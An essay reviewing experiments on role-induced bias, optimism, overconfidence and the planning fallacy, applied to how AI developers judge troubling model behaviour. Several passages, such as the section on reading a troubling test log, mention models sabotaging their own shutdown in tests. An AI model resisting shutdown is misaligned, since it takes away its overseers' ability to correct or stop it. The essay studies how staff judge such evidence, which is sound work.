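Most professional judgments take longer than 150 milliseconds. People who assess a product or a legal case read a long file of mixed evidence, and they usually know beforehand which side they are on. Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (1995) studied the effect of that knowledge in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*.

The experiment used a lawsuit over a collision between a motorcycle and a car, in which the plaintiff wanted $100,000. *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997), a later study that used the same case, describes the procedure. The experimenters randomly assigned one student in each pair to be the plaintiff and the other the defendant, and gave both the same 27 pages of testimony and background. A judge had already read these pages and decided on an award. Before negotiating, each student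 guessed the award, with a reward for accuracy. The pair then had 30 minutes to settle, and both sides paid more in legal fees the longer they took.

In the 1997 study of 98 business students, plaintiffs under the ordinary procedure guessed that the judge's award was $21,783 higher than defendants did. The actual award was only $30,560. Across the whole study, the two guesses were $6,562 apart on average in pairs that settled and $41,800 apart in pairs that didn't.

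In the 1995 experiment, some students learned their side before reading the file and others afterwards. When they negotiated, both groups had the same stakes and had read the same pages, so any difference had to come from reading with a side in mind. Pairs who knew their sides from the start settled less often. In *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, Hippel and Hoeppner (2019) repeated the experiment on computers and got largely the same results. In *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, Babcock and Loewenstein (1997) attribute the bias to selective evaluation of information.

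Little and Nunnari found something similar in a version of their ballot experiment that didn't reveal which party supported a proposition. They randomly assigned people to argue for or against it, and told some of them their position before they read the facts and others later. Among people who learned their position later, those assigned to argue in favor were about 7% more likely to say they would vote for the proposition than those assigned to argue against. The difference was nearly 12% among people who knew from the start. The groups remembered the facts about equally well, but people who knew they would argue in favor gradually became more supportive of the proposition as they read each new fact.

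Political loyalty had shown no such effect in the first version of the experiment. Having to argue for something may therefore bias people more than merely sympathizing with it.

### Forensic experts and the side that hired them

Unlike students, forensic psychologists and psychiatrists have professional experience and a code to uphold, and courts rely on them to estimate how dangerous an offender is. Their work in real trials can't show whether the side that hires them affects their judgment. The Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime* explains that lawyers look for experts who are likely to support them. A prosecution expert who gives high risk scores may therefore have been strict before being hired.

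Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, avoided this selection effect by deceiving the experts they studied. They attracted experienced, practicing experts with an offer of free training, then paid 108 of them to review offenders' files. They led some to believe they were consulting for the prosecution and others for the defense, but all the experts scored the same four files from past cases, according to Big Think. The experts used two well-researched risk instruments, which give an evaluator set items to score from the file.

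Experts who believed they were working for the prosecution tended to give the same offenders higher risk scores than experts who believed they were working for the defense. The largest difference was about 0.85 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, that means a randomly chosen prosecution expert would give a higher score than a randomly chosen defense expert about 73% of the time. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them*, Murrie expressed surprise at how easy the effect was to find.

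This experiment comes closest to the situation of a developer judging a risk. The participants were qualified, used established tools, and were estimating a danger to others. If they rated an offender too low, a stranger might suffer. The defense experts still gave lower scores than the experts on the other side, who had just as much reason to be careful about the offender's liberty. The experts leaned towards whoever hired them, so the study can't show that experts lean towards "safe" in general.

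Murrie and Boccaccini later sent the experts their scores so that they could compare themselves with the others, but the experts apparently still thought of bias as other people's problem, according to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*.

### Auditors, and what people believe in private

In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) tested whether people who speak for a side also come to believe what they say. An expert who adjusts a score to please a lawyer may privately hold a different view. If AI staff did the same, the company's problem would be getting them to voice the better judgments they already hold.

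One experiment began with 139 auditors from a Big Four accounting firm, averaging five years in the job, though nine later withdrew their answers. Each auditor read five short cases in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer. Half were asked to imagine that the company had hired them, and half that they worked for an outside investor. Those who imagined working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for the investor group. The company group's valuations were also somewhat more favorable to the company, but that difference wasn't statistically significant.

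The modest eight-point gap appeared even though the instruction was only a line in a questionnaire about an imaginary client and the auditors had reason to be careful about bias. They had recently joined from Arthur Andersen, which closed after a conviction for obstructing justice, and the consent form they signed was titled "Auditor independence and bias".

An auditor might think it proper to apply a stricter standard on behalf of an investor, so the experiment with auditors did not test private belief. To test it, Moore and colleagues ran an experiment with members of the public. They put 112 people into groups of four, each with a buyer, a seller and an agent for each side, and gave everyone the same information about a company for sale. The agents first advised their clients openly. Then each agent wrote down a valuation that only the experimenter would see, and could earn an extra $3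 by coming within $3 million of the value set by a panel of eight professors. The panel valued the company at $14 million.

In private, the sellers' agents valued the company at $17.6 million on average and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million, so they were apparently not just saying what their clients wanted to hear. Many suspected that their role had influenced them, but they badly underestimated how much. Buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their valuation by $130,000, but it was $4.2 million below the panel's. In another experiment with the same setup, 57% of agents bet that they were within $1.5 million of the panel's valuation, and only 25% were.

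Auditors may come to believe their own biased valuations, but the two results together don't show that they do. Moore and colleagues measured the private beliefs of people who had answered newspaper advertisements and campus flyers, and $3 gave those people little reason to think hard.

These experiments also cast doubt on money as the main cause of the bias. Agents on a flat fee still favoured their clients, although they gained nothing by it, and agents who earned more when their client did well were not significantly more biased. Getting to know the client personally made no clear difference either. But with only 56 agents spread over six conditions in each experiment, the experiments could easily have missed a moderate effect of money or friendship.

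### Whether a wish is needed

If people favor their own side even when they gain nothing by it, "motivated reasoning" may be the wrong name for the bias in these experiments. Spamann (2020), in *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, prefers the neutral term "role-induced bias".

Spamann's data came from 391 students at two leading American law schools. In groups of three, they acted out a Supreme Court hearing about insider trading, with one student arguing for each side and the third as the judge. They then predicted anonymously who would win the real case. More than half of the students who had argued for the government predicted that it would win, compared with fewer than 20% of those who had argued for the defendant. The student judges fell in between. In most classes, the exercise took 40 minutes or less, and the students had nothing to gain from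 either prediction.

One possible explanation is that people assemble a file of mixed evidence into a coherent story, giving more weight to facts that fit and less to facts that don't. The side they are assigned determines which story they start building. Spamann finds this more plausible than wishful thinking because the bias persists after people have given up the role and any motive that went with it, as Engel and Glöckner (2014) point out in *Role Induced Bias in Court*. Moore and colleagues similarly suggest that the arguments people had made for a client still came to mind most easily.

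The distinction matters more after someone leaves the role, since their judgment is skewed either way while they are in it. If wishing to release a model distorts an engineer's risk judgment, moving to another company should help to correct it. If the engineer has built up a story in which the model is harmless, they may still believe it in the next job. An observer who saw no change after the move could wrongly conclude that the engineer had never been biased and had held different beliefs from the start.

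Coherent stories can't easily explain Engelmann and colleagues' results, because judging a striped pattern doesn't involve building a legal argument. The laboratory evidence therefore supports two separate effects. Dread can distort how people perceive something ambiguous, and taking a side can distort how they interpret a complicated file. Prior beliefs don't explain either effect, because chance decided which pattern was threatening and who took which side. They could partly explain the results of Ditto and Lopez's saliva test, because participants came in expecting to be healthy, even though chance decided what the strip meant.

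Random assignment also doesn't reveal which group is wrong. Spamann notes that when two groups disagree about the same question, at least one must be wrong. But the law students on one side may have been accurate and those on the other badly biased.

### Expertise and numeracy

The findings on forensic experts and auditors show that training does not make people immune to motivated reasoning. *Does Disclosure of Conflict of Interest Increase or Decrease Bias?* reports an experiment in which experienced professional valuers also leaned towards their current client. Babcock and Loewenstein describe a self-serving sense of fairness outside the laboratory, among teachers' unions and school boards negotiating in Pennsylvania. Spamann cites a study in which practicing lawyers were too optimistic about their own cases, though lawyers partly choose which cases to take.

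These studies can't show whether training makes people less biased, because none of them compared experts with novices on the same task. Moore and colleagues report that more experienced auditors approved accounts about as often as less experienced ones. But the experienced auditors could have approved the same share overall while being less influenced by who the client was.

Babcock and colleagues argued in 1997 that experience alone probably does little to correct bias, because people would have to notice their bias, and noticing it would have to reduce it. A litigant who keeps receiving less than he expected may blame unfair judges for a long time before he suspects his own forecasts. The argument is plausible, but it applies best to fields where outcomes are rare and disputed.

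Skill with numbers might make motivated reasoning worse. Dan Kahan and colleagues reported in 2017 that when data threatened people's political views, the more numerate participants appeared more biased in reading it. Attempts to replicate this have had mixed results. The study also used political questions, so the objection about prior beliefs applies to it. Numerate people are better able to find real flaws in data, and they are more likely to look for them when they already have good reason to doubt the conclusion.

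### Reading a troubling test log

Suppose an engineer at an AI company reads the logs of a test in which the company's new model sabotaged its own shutdown. In some ways, the engineer is in a worse position than the people in these experiments, because the logs are long and ambiguous and the engineer knows whose model it is before reading them. An engineer who also has to draft the argument for release resembles Little and Nunnari's participants who knew their position from the start, more so than one who only has to read the logs. Sincerely believing that the test was faulty would not prove much, because Moore and colleagues' agents also seem to have been sincere.

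Unlike most of the participants, the engineer can get better evidence. Rewriting the prompt and rerunning the test, as Google DeepMind's team did, is rather like counting the dots. But Ditto and Lopez's result suggests a danger, because people keep checking longer when they dislike a result. If the engineer reruns only the alarming tests, some of those results will disappear by chance while falsely reassuring ones go uncorrected, and the extra evidence will make the overall picture less accurate.

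Other features of the experiments are harder to apply to AI companies. All the forensic experts believed they were working for one side of a dispute. An AI company may employ a tester to find dangerous behavior, and that role could push the tester's judgment towards alarm. An engineer has also chosen their employer, perhaps years ago, and may own shares in it. No experimenter can assign a stake of that size, and it isn't obvious that a larger stake would produce a larger bias. Money made little difference to Moore and colleagues' agents, and Spamann's students were no more biased after five days with their role than after half an hour, although the two groups also differed in other ways.

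Dread may also affect engineers differently. Engelmann and colleagues' participants could do nothing about the shock, so they had little to lose by ignoring it. An engineer can often do something about a danger, which is a reason to pay attention to it. But the engineer may dread finding a danger because it would mean a canceled release and months of lost work. The experiments with money suggest that people who see the release as something they already have and could lose would be more biased than people who see it as something they might gain. Engelmann and colleagues warn against using their figures to predict the size of the effect in any particular setting, and none of these experiments tested staff at an AI company.

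## Experiments on optimism, control and confidence

The experiments on motivated reasoning gave people a reason to prefer one answer. Many psychologists believe that even without such a reason, people are too optimistic about the future, overrate their influence over events and trust their own judgment too much. If so, a developer could underrate a danger without having any stake in the release. But the best-known studies behind this view have met serious challenges, and most of them concerned people's own lives or performance rather than harm to others.

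### Better odds than the average person

Neil Weinstein's *Unrealistic optimism about future life events* (1980) set the pattern for research on optimism bias. Weinstein asked 258 college students how their chances of experiencing 42 events compared with their classmates'. On average, the students thought they were more likely than their classmates to experience good events and less likely to experience bad ones. According to *Optimistic Bias*, an overview of the research, most of them thought they were less likely than other students to divorce or develop a drinking problem, and more likely to own a home and live past 80.

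Any one of these students may have been right, since some people do have a lower risk of divorce than others. Weinstein's evidence came from the whole group, in which risks above and below the average should cancel out. If the students on average claim to be safer than average, some of them must be mistaken. Later researchers usually collected answers on a scale from −3 ("much less likely than the average person") to +3 ("much more likely") and treated an average below zero for a bad event as optimism.

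Harris and Hahn (2011), in a critique also titled *Unrealistic optimism about future life events*, showed that people with no bias at all can produce such an average. Harris, de Molière and colleagues (2017), in *Unrealistic comparative optimism*, explain the argument with lung cancer, which affects about 6% of people in Britain. Imagine 100 people who know for certain whether they will get it. The six who will get it circle +3, the highest answer available. The other 94 know that their risk is below average, and cautiously circle −1. The average answer is

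(6 × 3 + 94 × −1) / 100 = −0.76

A researcher would call this group optimistic, although everyone in it knows the truth and has answered honestly. For the answers to average zero, the six future patients would have to circle a number near +16, but the scale stops at +3. Small samples make the problem worse because they often include too few future patients. If only five of the 100 people were future patients, the average would fall to −0.8.

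A scale without limits would not entirely remove the illusion of optimism. Suppose a disease strikes 5% of people but everyone believes it strikes 10%, since noisy guesses about a small number tend to be too high. Everyone then takes a test that comes back positive for 80% of those who will get the disease and 20% of those who won't. About 23% of people test positive, and by Bayes' rule they raise their estimates of their own risk from 10% to 31%. The other 77% lower theirs to 2.7%. The average estimate is now about 9.2%, so people look optimistic compared with the 10% they believe to be average, even though they greatly overestimate the true average risk of 5%.

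Rare good events offer a way to test the two explanations against each other. Wishful thinkers should expect more than their fair share of them. But the arithmetic that produces false optimism about rare diseases should produce false pessimism about rare good events, because most people will never experience one. Kruger and Burrus (2004), in *Egocentrism and Focalism in Unrealistic Optimism (and Pessimism)*, found this pessimism. They concluded that people think about their own low chances and forget that everyone else's are low too, which is a real error but not a wishful one. Harris and colleagues ran five studies that controlled for the statistical distortions and found no remaining optimism. In two of the studies, people even overestimated the chance of severe outcomes relative to neutral ones.

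The same problem would affect a survey of AI developers. If one of twenty models had a dangerous tendency, and testing gave developers some idea of which one, the developers of most of the other nineteen could correctly call their model safer than average. Researchers could identify an error only if several teams each claimed to have the safest model, or if someone later checked the models.

### Learning from good and bad news

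A newer method looks at how people revise their beliefs instead of how they compare themselves with the average person. In *How unrealistic optimism is maintained in the face of reality*, Sharot, Korn and Dolan (2011) asked 19 people in a brain scanner to estimate their chances of suffering 80 misfortunes, such as robbery or Alzheimer's disease. After each estimate, they showed the participant the average probability for someone in similar circumstances. In a second session, participants estimated all the chances again.

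The paper illustrates the result with a person who puts their risk of cancer at 40%, learns that the average is 30%, and lowers the estimate to 31%. Another person starts at 10%, sees the same average, and raises it only to 14%. Across the experiment, each extra point of error moved people's estimates by 0.72 points when the news was good and by 0.33 points when it was bad. People remembered good and bad figures equally well, so forgetting can't explain the difference. The scans also suggested that activity in one frontal region of the brain tracked bad news less closely in more optimistic people, but 19 participants are too few to support much of a conclusion.

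If developers learned from tests in this way, they could see a balanced series of good and bad results and still grow steadily more confident that a model was safe. The method is therefore more relevant than Weinstein's to how developers judge troubling model behavior, and the dispute over it is worth following.

Shah, Harris and colleagues argue in *A pessimistic view of optimistic belief updating* (2016) that the unequal updating is also a statistical artifact. The figure shown to participants describes an average person, and participants may have good reasons to think they differ from the average. Garrett and Sharot, who defend the original finding in *Optimistic update bias holds firm* (2017), illustrate one of the resulting problems with an example about robbery. A woman might think that her own chance of being robbed is 10% and that the chance for people like her is 40%. She then learns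 that the true average is 30%. The experimenter records this as bad news because 30% is higher than 10%, even though she has just learned that robbery is rarer than she thought.

By Bayes' rule, she should lower her estimate from 10% to 6.7%. Her odds of being robbed were 1 to 9 and she believed the average person's were 2 to 3, so her odds were one-sixth of the average. The new average of 30% is odds of 3 to 7, and one-sixth of that is 1 to 14. If she updates this way, the experimenter will record that she became more optimistic after bad news.

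Shah and colleagues found that simulated people who followed Bayes' rule could look optimistic in this task. When they asked real people about good events, the participants looked pessimistic, which is what a flaw in the task should produce. They found no evidence of optimistic updating in their five experiments and concluded that nobody had yet devised a robust test for it.

In reply, Garrett and Sharot accept that experimenters can misclassify good news as bad, but say it happens too rarely to matter. Two earlier studies had asked participants to estimate the average risk, and people still updated more for good news when the researchers used those estimates to classify the news. They add that the simulation assumed 93% of people had grounds to think their own risk was below average. Participants in one of Garrett and Sharot's studies showed no such tendency overall, and without it, people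 who follow Bayes' rule should respond equally to good and bad news.

Garrett and Sharot also attribute the pessimism about good events to the choice of events. Most of the probabilities in the critics' lists were low, so people who first estimated too high had further to move than people who first estimated too low. They simulated 1,000 experiments in which imaginary participants answered at random. The critics' lists produced false optimism about bad events and false pessimism about good ones every time. Lists centered on 50% produced a false bias only 5% of the time, about the rate expected by chance.

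They then ran a new study with 142 people, using everyday events that might happen in the next month and probabilities centered on 50%. Hobbs, Vozarova and colleagues (2022), in *Is depression associated with reduced optimistic belief updating?*, ran an independent replication whose authors include Punit Shah, the lead author of the 2016 critique. The average shifts, in percentage points, were:

| Study | Kind of event | Shift after good news | Shift after bad news |
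|---|---|---|---|
| Garrett and Sharot, 2017 | Bad | 10.7 | 6.6 |
| Garrett and Sharot, 2017 | Good | 8.7 | 7.8 |
| Hobbs and colleagues, healthy participants | Bad | 12.5 | 8.0 |
| Hobbs and colleagues, healthy participants | Good | 7.8 | 7.8 |

Both studies found a clear difference for bad events. For good events, one found a small difference and the other found none, which a general wish for a bright future doesn't easily explain. Marks and Baines (2017), in *Optimistic belief updating despite inclusion of positive life events*, found optimistic updating when they reused half of the critics' events and balanced the size of people's errors, but they tested only 51 people. All three studies excluded people with signs of depression or separated them from the other participants. Hobbs and colleagues found that people with these signs lacked the bias for bad events.

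People neither hope for nor dread neutral events such as buying laundry detergent. If they still respond unequally to learning that such an event is more or less likely than they thought, the task must be causing the difference. Burton, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Optimism where there is none*, reported this effect in three experiments with 300 people. They also found that the results changed with the sample and the method of analysis in ways they couldn't interpret.

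Garrett and Sharot (2023), in *There is no belief update bias for neutral events*, looked at the same data and found that the pooled results had left out a fourth experiment, with 200 people. When they included it, the effect remained significant in only one of the four supplementary analyses. The p-values in the other three were 0.06 or 0.07, just above the usual threshold, so they are poor evidence that the effect is absent. Garrett and Sharot also tested 100 new people with a balanced list of events and found no difference in their main analysis. But two secondary analyses showed a significant effect in one direction and another showed one in the opposite direction, which tends to support the complaint that the answer depends on the method.

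People who take the standard task therefore tend to change their estimates more after good news about misfortunes than after bad news. It is still uncertain whether a wish causes the difference, and the effect varies. *A descriptive Bayesian account of optimism in belief revision* compared each participant with the rational standard and found pessimistic updating more often than optimistic updating. A sizable share of participants were largely rational. *Effects of experiencing the COVID-19 pandemic on optimistically biased belief updating* compared 58 people tested outside the pandemic with 65 tested during it, and reported that the bias faded in the pandemic group. Developers who have just lived through a serious incident might likewise take bad news more seriously, but that study compared different people, so it can't show that the danger itself changed anyone.

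### Optimism about other people's risks

The few studies that asked about risks to other people, which are most of what a developer judges, don't agree.

The gap people see between their own risk and other people's depends on who the other people are. *The effect of target group size on risk judgments and unrealistic optimism* describes a 1986 study in which students rated their own risk below the average student's, but about equal to that of their closest friend, a sibling or a parent. Either people extend their optimism to those they know, or they readily assign high risks to an abstract average person. An engineer who followed this pattern might see less danger for colleagues who use a model than for "the public".

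People may also update their beliefs differently for risks to themselves and risks to others. Garrett and Sharot (2014), in *How Robust Is the Optimistic Update Bias for Estimating Self-Risk and Population Base Rates?*, found that people changed their estimates more after good news than after bad news for both their own risks and risks to the whole population. Prior beliefs could account for the bias about population risks, but not the bias about their own. Climate change is closer to the developer's case, since it harms many people at once. In the first study in *Optimistic bias in updating beliefs about climate change*, 43% of participants gave more weight to good news and 48% to bad news, with no significant difference overall.

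In 2018, Andreas Kappes and colleagues found instead that people updated optimistically about the futures of friends and even strangers. More generous people did this more, and the bias grew when the experimenters made participants care more about a stranger. If that is right, concern for the public wouldn't reliably make developers more careful, and it could make bad news about the public more painful and so easier to discount, much as denial spreads in Bénabou's model among people who would suffer from the truth. However, the experiments used the disputed updating task, and participants had not caused the misfortunes they were judging. None of these studies made people answerable for underestimating a danger, as a developer may later be.

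### Choosing one's own lottery ticket

Clark and Wohl describe Langer's most famous experiment on the illusion of control, in which office workers could buy a $1 lottery ticket, a card with a picture of a football player. Some workers chose their card and others had no choice. Every card had the same chance of winning, but the workers who had chosen were twice as likely to refuse to sell theirs when the experimenter asked.

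Langer took this to mean that choosing made people feel more likely to win. But refusing to sell is indirect evidence of that belief. Someone might keep a card because they like the player, or because they would regret selling a card they had picked if it won.

Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021) later asked people directly, in 17 experiments with 10,825 participants for *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?* They found that choice rarely made people feel more likely to get the outcome they wanted unless it really did improve their chances. In the exceptions, some participants already believed that the options differed. Someone who thinks 7 is lucky will pick ticket 7 and expect it to win, while someone given a random ticket will usually get one they don't think is lucky. This is a selection effect, because choice lets people take the tickets they already overrate.

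This removes the best-known cause of the illusion of control but doesn't show that the illusion is a myth. In 1996, Paul Presson and Victor Benassi pooled 53 experiments that used a range of tasks and found an effect overall. But participants in such experiments often have no influence over the result, so the only mistake they can make is to overestimate their influence. A person who judged their influence honestly but inaccurately would therefore seem to have an illusion of control in a lottery, and the opposite illusion in a task they fully controlled, where they could only underestimate it.

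In 2003, Mark Fenton-O'Creevy and colleagues tested 107 professional traders at investment banks in London. Each trader watched a moving line on a screen, much like a share price, and tried to push it up with three keys, without knowing whether the keys worked. The traders who thought they had more influence over the line, which in fact the keys did not affect, tended to earn less and did worse on risk management and contribution to profits.

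The study shows that the illusion of control occurs among professionals and is associated with poor performance. Because traders mostly risk their bank's money, it is also closer than lottery experiments to situations where the illusion could harm others. It doesn't show that the illusion caused the poor performance, since traders who are slow to notice that a key has no effect may also be slow to notice other things. Because the keys did nothing, the study also can't show how much people overestimate control that is partly real, such as AI staff's control over a model.

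### Hard tasks and easy tasks

Honest but inaccurate judgment also explains much of what people call overconfidence. Moore and Healy found that people overestimated their scores on hard quizzes but thought that others had done better. On easy quizzes, people underestimated their scores but thought that they had beaten the others.

Both patterns can arise if people reason like the quiz taker who suspected trick questions, and settle between the score they expected and their impression of the score they earned. In a simple version of this account,

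estimate = expected score + w × (impression − expected score)

where w lies between 0 and 1 and is larger when the impression is more reliable. Suppose people expect 5 out of 10 on a typical quiz and give their impression of their own score a weight of 0.8. How they did is also a clue to how others did, since it tells them whether the quiz was hard, but it is a weaker clue, so they give it a weight of 0.6. On a hard quiz with an average score of 2, and an easy one with an average of 8, the average estimates are:

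| Quiz | True average | Estimate of own score | Estimate of others' scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 2 | 2.6 | 3.2 |
| Easy | 8 | 7.4 | 6.8 |

On the hard quiz, people overrate themselves by 0.6 points but think they did 0.6 points worse than everyone else. Both errors reverse on the easy quiz and cancel out across the two. A researcher who used only one kind of quiz would therefore conclude that people generally overrate their performance, or that they generally underrate it, depending on the quiz's difficulty.

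Working out why a large AI model sabotaged a shutdown is hard, so Moore and Healy's account suggests that staff will overestimate how well they do it but expect rival teams to do better. The second prediction fits badly with reports that staff at competing companies each think their own employer is the more responsible. The account could still explain this belief if staff find it easy to be responsible, for instance because they judge responsibility by their intentions. Or the belief may have another source, such as loyalty or hiring.

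The formula for quiz scores also applies to probabilities. People with poor information who estimate honestly will tend to overestimate the probability of a rare harm and underestimate that of a common one. So if developers underestimate the probability of an unlikely disaster, something other than poor information must be lowering their estimates.

### Ranges that are too narrow

Moore and Healy found overprecision more persistent than overestimation or overplacement, which can disappear or reverse depending on how difficult the task is. Researchers usually measure overprecision by asking people for a range that they are 90% sure contains the right answer. Moore and Healy report that such ranges typically contain the answer less than half the time.

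Suppose an engineer forecasts ten test results for the company's next model and gives a 90% range for each, but only five results fall inside their ranges. A well-calibrated forecaster, whose 90% ranges contain the result about 90% of the time, would expect around nine. If the ten results are independent, such a forecaster would get five or fewer only about once in 600 sets of ten forecasts, so the engineer's ranges are almost certainly too narrow. Seven results inside the ranges would be much weaker evidence, because a well-calibrated forecaster would get seven or fewer about 7% of the time.

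Ranges that are too narrow most distort the estimated chances of unlikely outcomes. In one forecast, the engineer expects 20 to 40 out of 1,000 attempts to get dangerous advice from the model to succeed, with 30 as the best guess. The company would postpone the release if more than 50 succeeded. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve, the engineer's range implies about a 1 in 2,000 chance of postponement. But the engineer's past ranges caught only half of the results, which means they were about 41% as wide as they should have been. Correcting this range for that record raises the chance to about 1 in 11, even though the best guess stays at 30.

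A wider range also makes a result below 10 more likely, so overprecision makes people underrate a danger only when their best guess is already reassuring, as it often will be in a team preparing a release. Unlike optimism about one's own health, overprecision doesn't depend on who would be harmed, since the questions in these studies are typically about dates, distances and other facts unrelated to the participant's own life.

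In 2004, Jack Soll and Joshua Klayman confirmed that the ranges people estimate are too narrow, sometimes only 40% as wide as their knowledge justified, but the size of the error varied greatly with how the researchers asked for the range. People who chose between two possible answers and said how sure they were showed much less overconfidence. An engineer who decides whether a troubling result reflects a real tendency or a faulty test is choosing between two answers, while one who has to say how often a model will fail, or how much damage it could do, is estimating a range.

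## Engineers' forecasts compared with outcomes

Research on the planning fallacy can compare how long a team expected a real project to take with how long it took, which avoids most of the statistical disputes over optimism bias. Judgments about rare disasters can seldom be checked this way.

### Students, engineers and builders

The thesis students in the study by Buehler and colleagues expected to finish in 33.9 days on average but took 55.5. Those averages leave out four students who still hadn't finished two semesters later. Fewer than a third met their own best estimate. The researchers also asked when the students would finish if everything went as poorly as it possibly could. These worst-case forecasts averaged 48.6 days, about a week less than the students took, and fewer than half met even those.

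Students who predicted a later finish date for their thesis tended to finish later, with a correlation of 0.77, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship. The forecasts were a good guide to which students would take longer, but most were too early.

In a second study, students were 74% sure on average that they would finish an academic project by the date they gave, but they finished only 37% of the projects by then. Students who had been told that the purpose was to check their accuracy were just as optimistic as the others, so a wish to make a good impression probably doesn't explain the error. In a third study, students thought aloud while making a forecast. On average, 71% of their thoughts were about their plans for the project, 3% about what might go wrong, and 1% about problems they had met on earlier projects.

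The evidence about professionals is more limited but similar. Buehler and colleagues cite a 1970 study in which engineers consistently underestimated how long it would take to overhaul equipment in power stations. *Backward planning* reports that later researchers found the same tendency in many personal, academic and work-related tasks.

Some construction projects have overrun by far more. In 1957, planners expected the Sydney Opera House to open in early 1963 and cost $7 million. A scaled-down version opened in 1973 and cost $102 million. Montreal's mayor promised that the 1976 Olympics would cost $120 million, but the retractable stadium roof alone eventually cost that much, and builders finished it 13 years late. People remember these projects because they went so badly, so they don't show how large a typical overrun is. Measuring that requires a sample chosen without regard to the result.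 *Planning for the planning fallacy* describes such a study, in which Bent Flyvbjerg and his colleagues compared predicted with actual costs for a large set of projects.

### Causes of overruns

Buehler and colleagues attribute much of the error to people imagining the steps of the plan and adding up the time, while leaving out past delays on similar projects. When the researchers had students connect their past experiences to the task at hand, the bias disappeared.

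Planners may also deliberately understate a project's cost or duration to get it approved. A team leader at an AI company might expect a fix to take ten weeks but promise it in two, because an executive who heard "ten weeks" would cancel the release.

A third cause of overruns is choosing the lowest estimate, which can produce them even when the forecasters are unbiased and honest. Suppose a client wants software that will cost $1 million to build, and five equally competent firms honestly estimate the cost and bid $700,000, $850,000, $1 million, $1.15 million and $1.3 million. The estimates are right on average, but the client chooses the lowest bid and the project overruns by 43%. The same selection effect makes Van den Steen's builders underrate the risk of what they build. A manager could produce it inside a company by asking several teams how soon they could fix a model and giving the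 job to the team with the earliest date.

The students had no approval to win and no rivals to underbid, so the planning fallacy can occur without deliberate understatement or selection of the lowest bid. In a company, all three may affect the same date. Private estimates would help to separate them, because a team that deliberately understates its schedule should give a later date in private, when only accuracy counts, than it gave its manager. If choosing the lowest bid is the cause, the losing bids should be about right on average, or too high.

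### Programmers who felt faster

The planning fallacy concerns how long a task will take. METR, an organization that measures what AI models can do, ran a trial in which programmers instead forecast how much AI tools would help them. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code, and most had strict quality standards.

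Each programmer listed real tasks, such as fixing bugs, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. For almost every task, the researchers then used a simulated coin flip to decide whether the programmer could use AI. When allowed to use AI, programmers mostly chose Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models. They could also choose not to use it if they thought it wouldn't help.

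The programmers forecast that access to AI would reduce the time they needed to complete tasks by 24%. Over 246 tasks, it increased that time by 19%. After the study, they still estimated that AI had reduced it by 20%.

With so few programmers, the size of the slowdown is uncertain, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 2% to 39%. But even a 2% slowdown is far from the 20% time saving the programmers believed in. The slowdown showed up in their own records of how long they spent on each task. But nobody did the same task both with and without AI, so a programmer who finished a task in two hours with AI could not see that it might have taken less time without it.

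Screen recordings showed that programmers with AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and searching for information, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for the AI and checking its work. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. Some said that working with AI took less effort, so they may have mistaken ease for speed, but Becker and colleagues found no clear evidence that trading speed for ease caused the slowdown. They concluded that overoptimism was probably one of the causes, because people who expected the AI to help kept using it on tasks where it didn't.

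As with the theses, the programmers were fairly good at telling long tasks from short ones. The correlation between forecast and actual times was 0.64 with AI and 0.59 without it. But they were wrong about how AI affected those times, and using it hardly changed their minds.

Outsiders' forecasts were even less accurate than the programmers' own. The researchers described the trial to 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts, some of them from frontier AI companies, and offered to pay them more for better forecasts. The economists predicted that AI would cut the programmers' working time by 39%, and the machine-learning experts predicted 38%. Since none of them was forecasting their own work, a widely shared belief in AI's usefulness, based perhaps on its high test scores, explains the forecasts better than the programmers' attachment to their own projects. It doesn't fully explain why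 the programmers still believed AI was useful after many hours with the tools.

AI staff can be in the same position when they judge a safety measure. If a team adds a new training step and sees less sabotage the following month, it doesn't know how much sabotage there would have been without the step. The team could keep overrating the step until someone compares results with and without it.

### How later measurements changed the picture

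The slowdown dates from early 2025, and AI tools have improved greatly since then. In August 2025, METR began a second experiment with 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones, who completed more than 800 tasks (METR, 2026).

| Participants | Tools used | Change in time when AI was allowed | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 original programmers | February to June 2025 | 19% more | 2% more to 39% more |
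| 10 of the same programmers | From August 2025 | 18% less | 38% less to 9% more |
| 47 new programmers | From August 2025 | 4% less | 15% less to 9% more |

METR believes that the second experiment underestimates the benefit of AI because of a selection effect. Many programmers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, and some declined to take part. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back tasks that they didn't want to risk having to do without AI. One participant completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged others from taking part.

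Programmers' forecasts again seem to have had some value for ranking tasks by how much AI would help, even if they misjudged the size of the effect. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalyzed the data and put the average time saving at 6%, but at 12% for tasks that the programmers had expected AI to shorten substantially.

By 2026, the evidence from inside AI companies pointed to a large speedup. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal view that some colleagues dispute, started from Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Code is only part of research, so Kwa used a standard economic formula:

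U = M^β

Here M is the factor by which code output increased, β is the share of working time that researchers spent on coding before AI, and U is the factor by which a researcher's total output increased. With M at 8 and β at one half, U is the square root of 8, or about 2.8. If AI writes 1.83 times as many lines to do the same job, a rough guess from METR's first trial, the real increase in code is 4.4-fold and U falls to about 2.1. Kwa's central estimate was 2.5.

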